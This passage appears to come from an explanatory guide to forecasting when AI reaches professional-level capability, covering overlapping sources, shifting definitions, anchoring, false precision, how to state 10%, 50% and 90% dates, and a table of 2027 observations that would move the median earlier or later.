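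Similar sources should share one weight. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example finds a second speed-up model, built on the same data and giving the same probabilities, and adds it with another 40 points of weight. Once the weights are scaled back to 100%, the two models together have 57%, and the median moves from spring 2031 to spring 2030 although the forecaster has learned nothing new. A good test for overlap is to remove one piece of evidence, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, from every source that uses it and see how far the combined forecast moves.

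Definitions can change partway through an argument. A forecaster might start by predicting when AI can do 99% of remote occupations, rely on a trend in programming, mention that AI writes most of the code at leading companies, and finish with a date for superintelligence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people mean by AI timelines, from the first system with some ability to everyone's death. A forecaster can find this error by writing the event beside every number and looking for places where the event changes without any conversion.

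Forecasters tend to anchor on famous dates. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, confirms that the overall timeline of *AI 2027* was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The year that thousands of readers remember therefore came from one person's median. Mowshowitz thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he puts the chance of even SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A forecast is probably anchored if it gives the same year for several events of different difficulty, or if the forecaster keeps the year after the main reason for it no longer holds. One remedy is to choose all the inputs before calculating the date. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried to do this in August, though Lifland looked at the results of a simplified model before setting the inputs for uplift.

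False precision is the easiest error to see. A median of "17 April 2031" would be far too precise if a modest change of weights moved it by three years. Even "126 days" is more precise than a model of an unprecedented event can be, and Gould and Bostock also give the figure as "about four months". Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a survey question can shift its answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A forecast can reasonably give a season for an event expected next year, but a single year is precise enough for one expected in the 2030s, and a decade for one expected later.

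### Writing the forecast down

A complete statement also needs the 10% and 90% dates. Suppose the three sources in the worked example give 25%, 3% and 1% by the end of 2027, and 97%, 96% and 71% by the end of 2075. The weighted totals are 11% and 90%. The forecaster could then write:

There is a 50% chance that by 2031 some company's laboratory will have a single AI system that can do 99% of the fully remote occupations that existed in 2023. It must do each at least as well as the median person paid to do it, after at most six months of training and at no more than that person's cost. There is a 10% chance of this by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by the mid-2070s. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down and that investment holds up. Without those assumptions, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates become 2028, 2033 and the late 2070s. If such a system arrives by 2030, it will most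 likely be a transformer language model with further reinforcement learning. If it arrives later, a system with a new kind of lasting memory is about as likely. The main reasons to expect an early date are the growth in time horizons and the evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. The main reasons to expect a late date are AI's low success rate on whole freelance projects and its poor learning on the job. Giving expert panels more weight would move the median to about 2034.

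The numbers are still invented, but the statement is specific enough for readers to disagree with particular parts of it. They can use an earlier date if they need AI to handle only 90% of occupations or, if they distrust the evidence from Anthropic, lower its weight and recalculate.

### What should change the forecast

The median will change as time passes. The speed-up model gave a 60% chance that professional-level AI would arrive by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, the model's weight falls from 40% to 23%, while the trend's rises to 41% and the panel's to 36%. The no-slowdown median then moves from spring 2031 to autumn 2035, a shift of about four and a half years, although only two years have passed.

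Other observations change the weights in the same way. One example would be an AI system that learns an unfamiliar job over eight weeks and rarely repeats a corrected mistake. The forecaster might give this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if the speed-up model is right, 30% if the trend is right and 10% if the panel is right. If it happens by then, the speed-up model's weight rises to 61% and the median moves to autumn 2029. If it doesn't, the median moves to early 2033.

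The sizes below are rough judgements for someone who starts with the worked example's median of spring 2031 for the professional level.

| Observation during 2027 | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| A system learns a new job over eight weeks and rarely repeats corrected mistakes | Earlier | 18 months; more for the 15-year-old level |
| No system does so by the end of the year | Later | Almost two years; more for the 15-year-old level |
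| The best score on the Remote Labor Index passes 50% | Earlier | About a year |
| That score stays below 25% | Later | One to two years |
| Outside investigators find that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a second company | Earlier | 6 to 12 months |
| They find a speed-up of only 1.2 or 1.3 times | Later | About a year |
| The doubling time for time horizons lengthens to seven months | Later | One to two years |
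| Spending on data centres falls by half | Later | One to two years |
| The United States and China agree on limits that each can verify | Later | Several years |
| AI solves another famous mathematical problem | Neither | Almost nothing |

It helps to choose such observations in advance. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from early 2025, did so for AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Its writer expected a fast path to bring major progress on many indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The indicators included much better reasoning, useful agents, success at tasks without clear answers, and at least one breakthrough a year, preferably one that allowed continual learning. So far, reasoning has improved faster than the post required, and agents can finish software tasks that take people a week. But the best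 agents still fail on most freelance projects and rely mainly on notes to learn on the job.

Sarma and colleagues suggest abandoning the assumptions behind later dates if AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. The first could happen very soon, since two working weeks is only one doubling beyond the time horizon reported in November. A forecaster who already relies on the trend should therefore hardly change their median if it happens in the spring, and should move the median later if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027.
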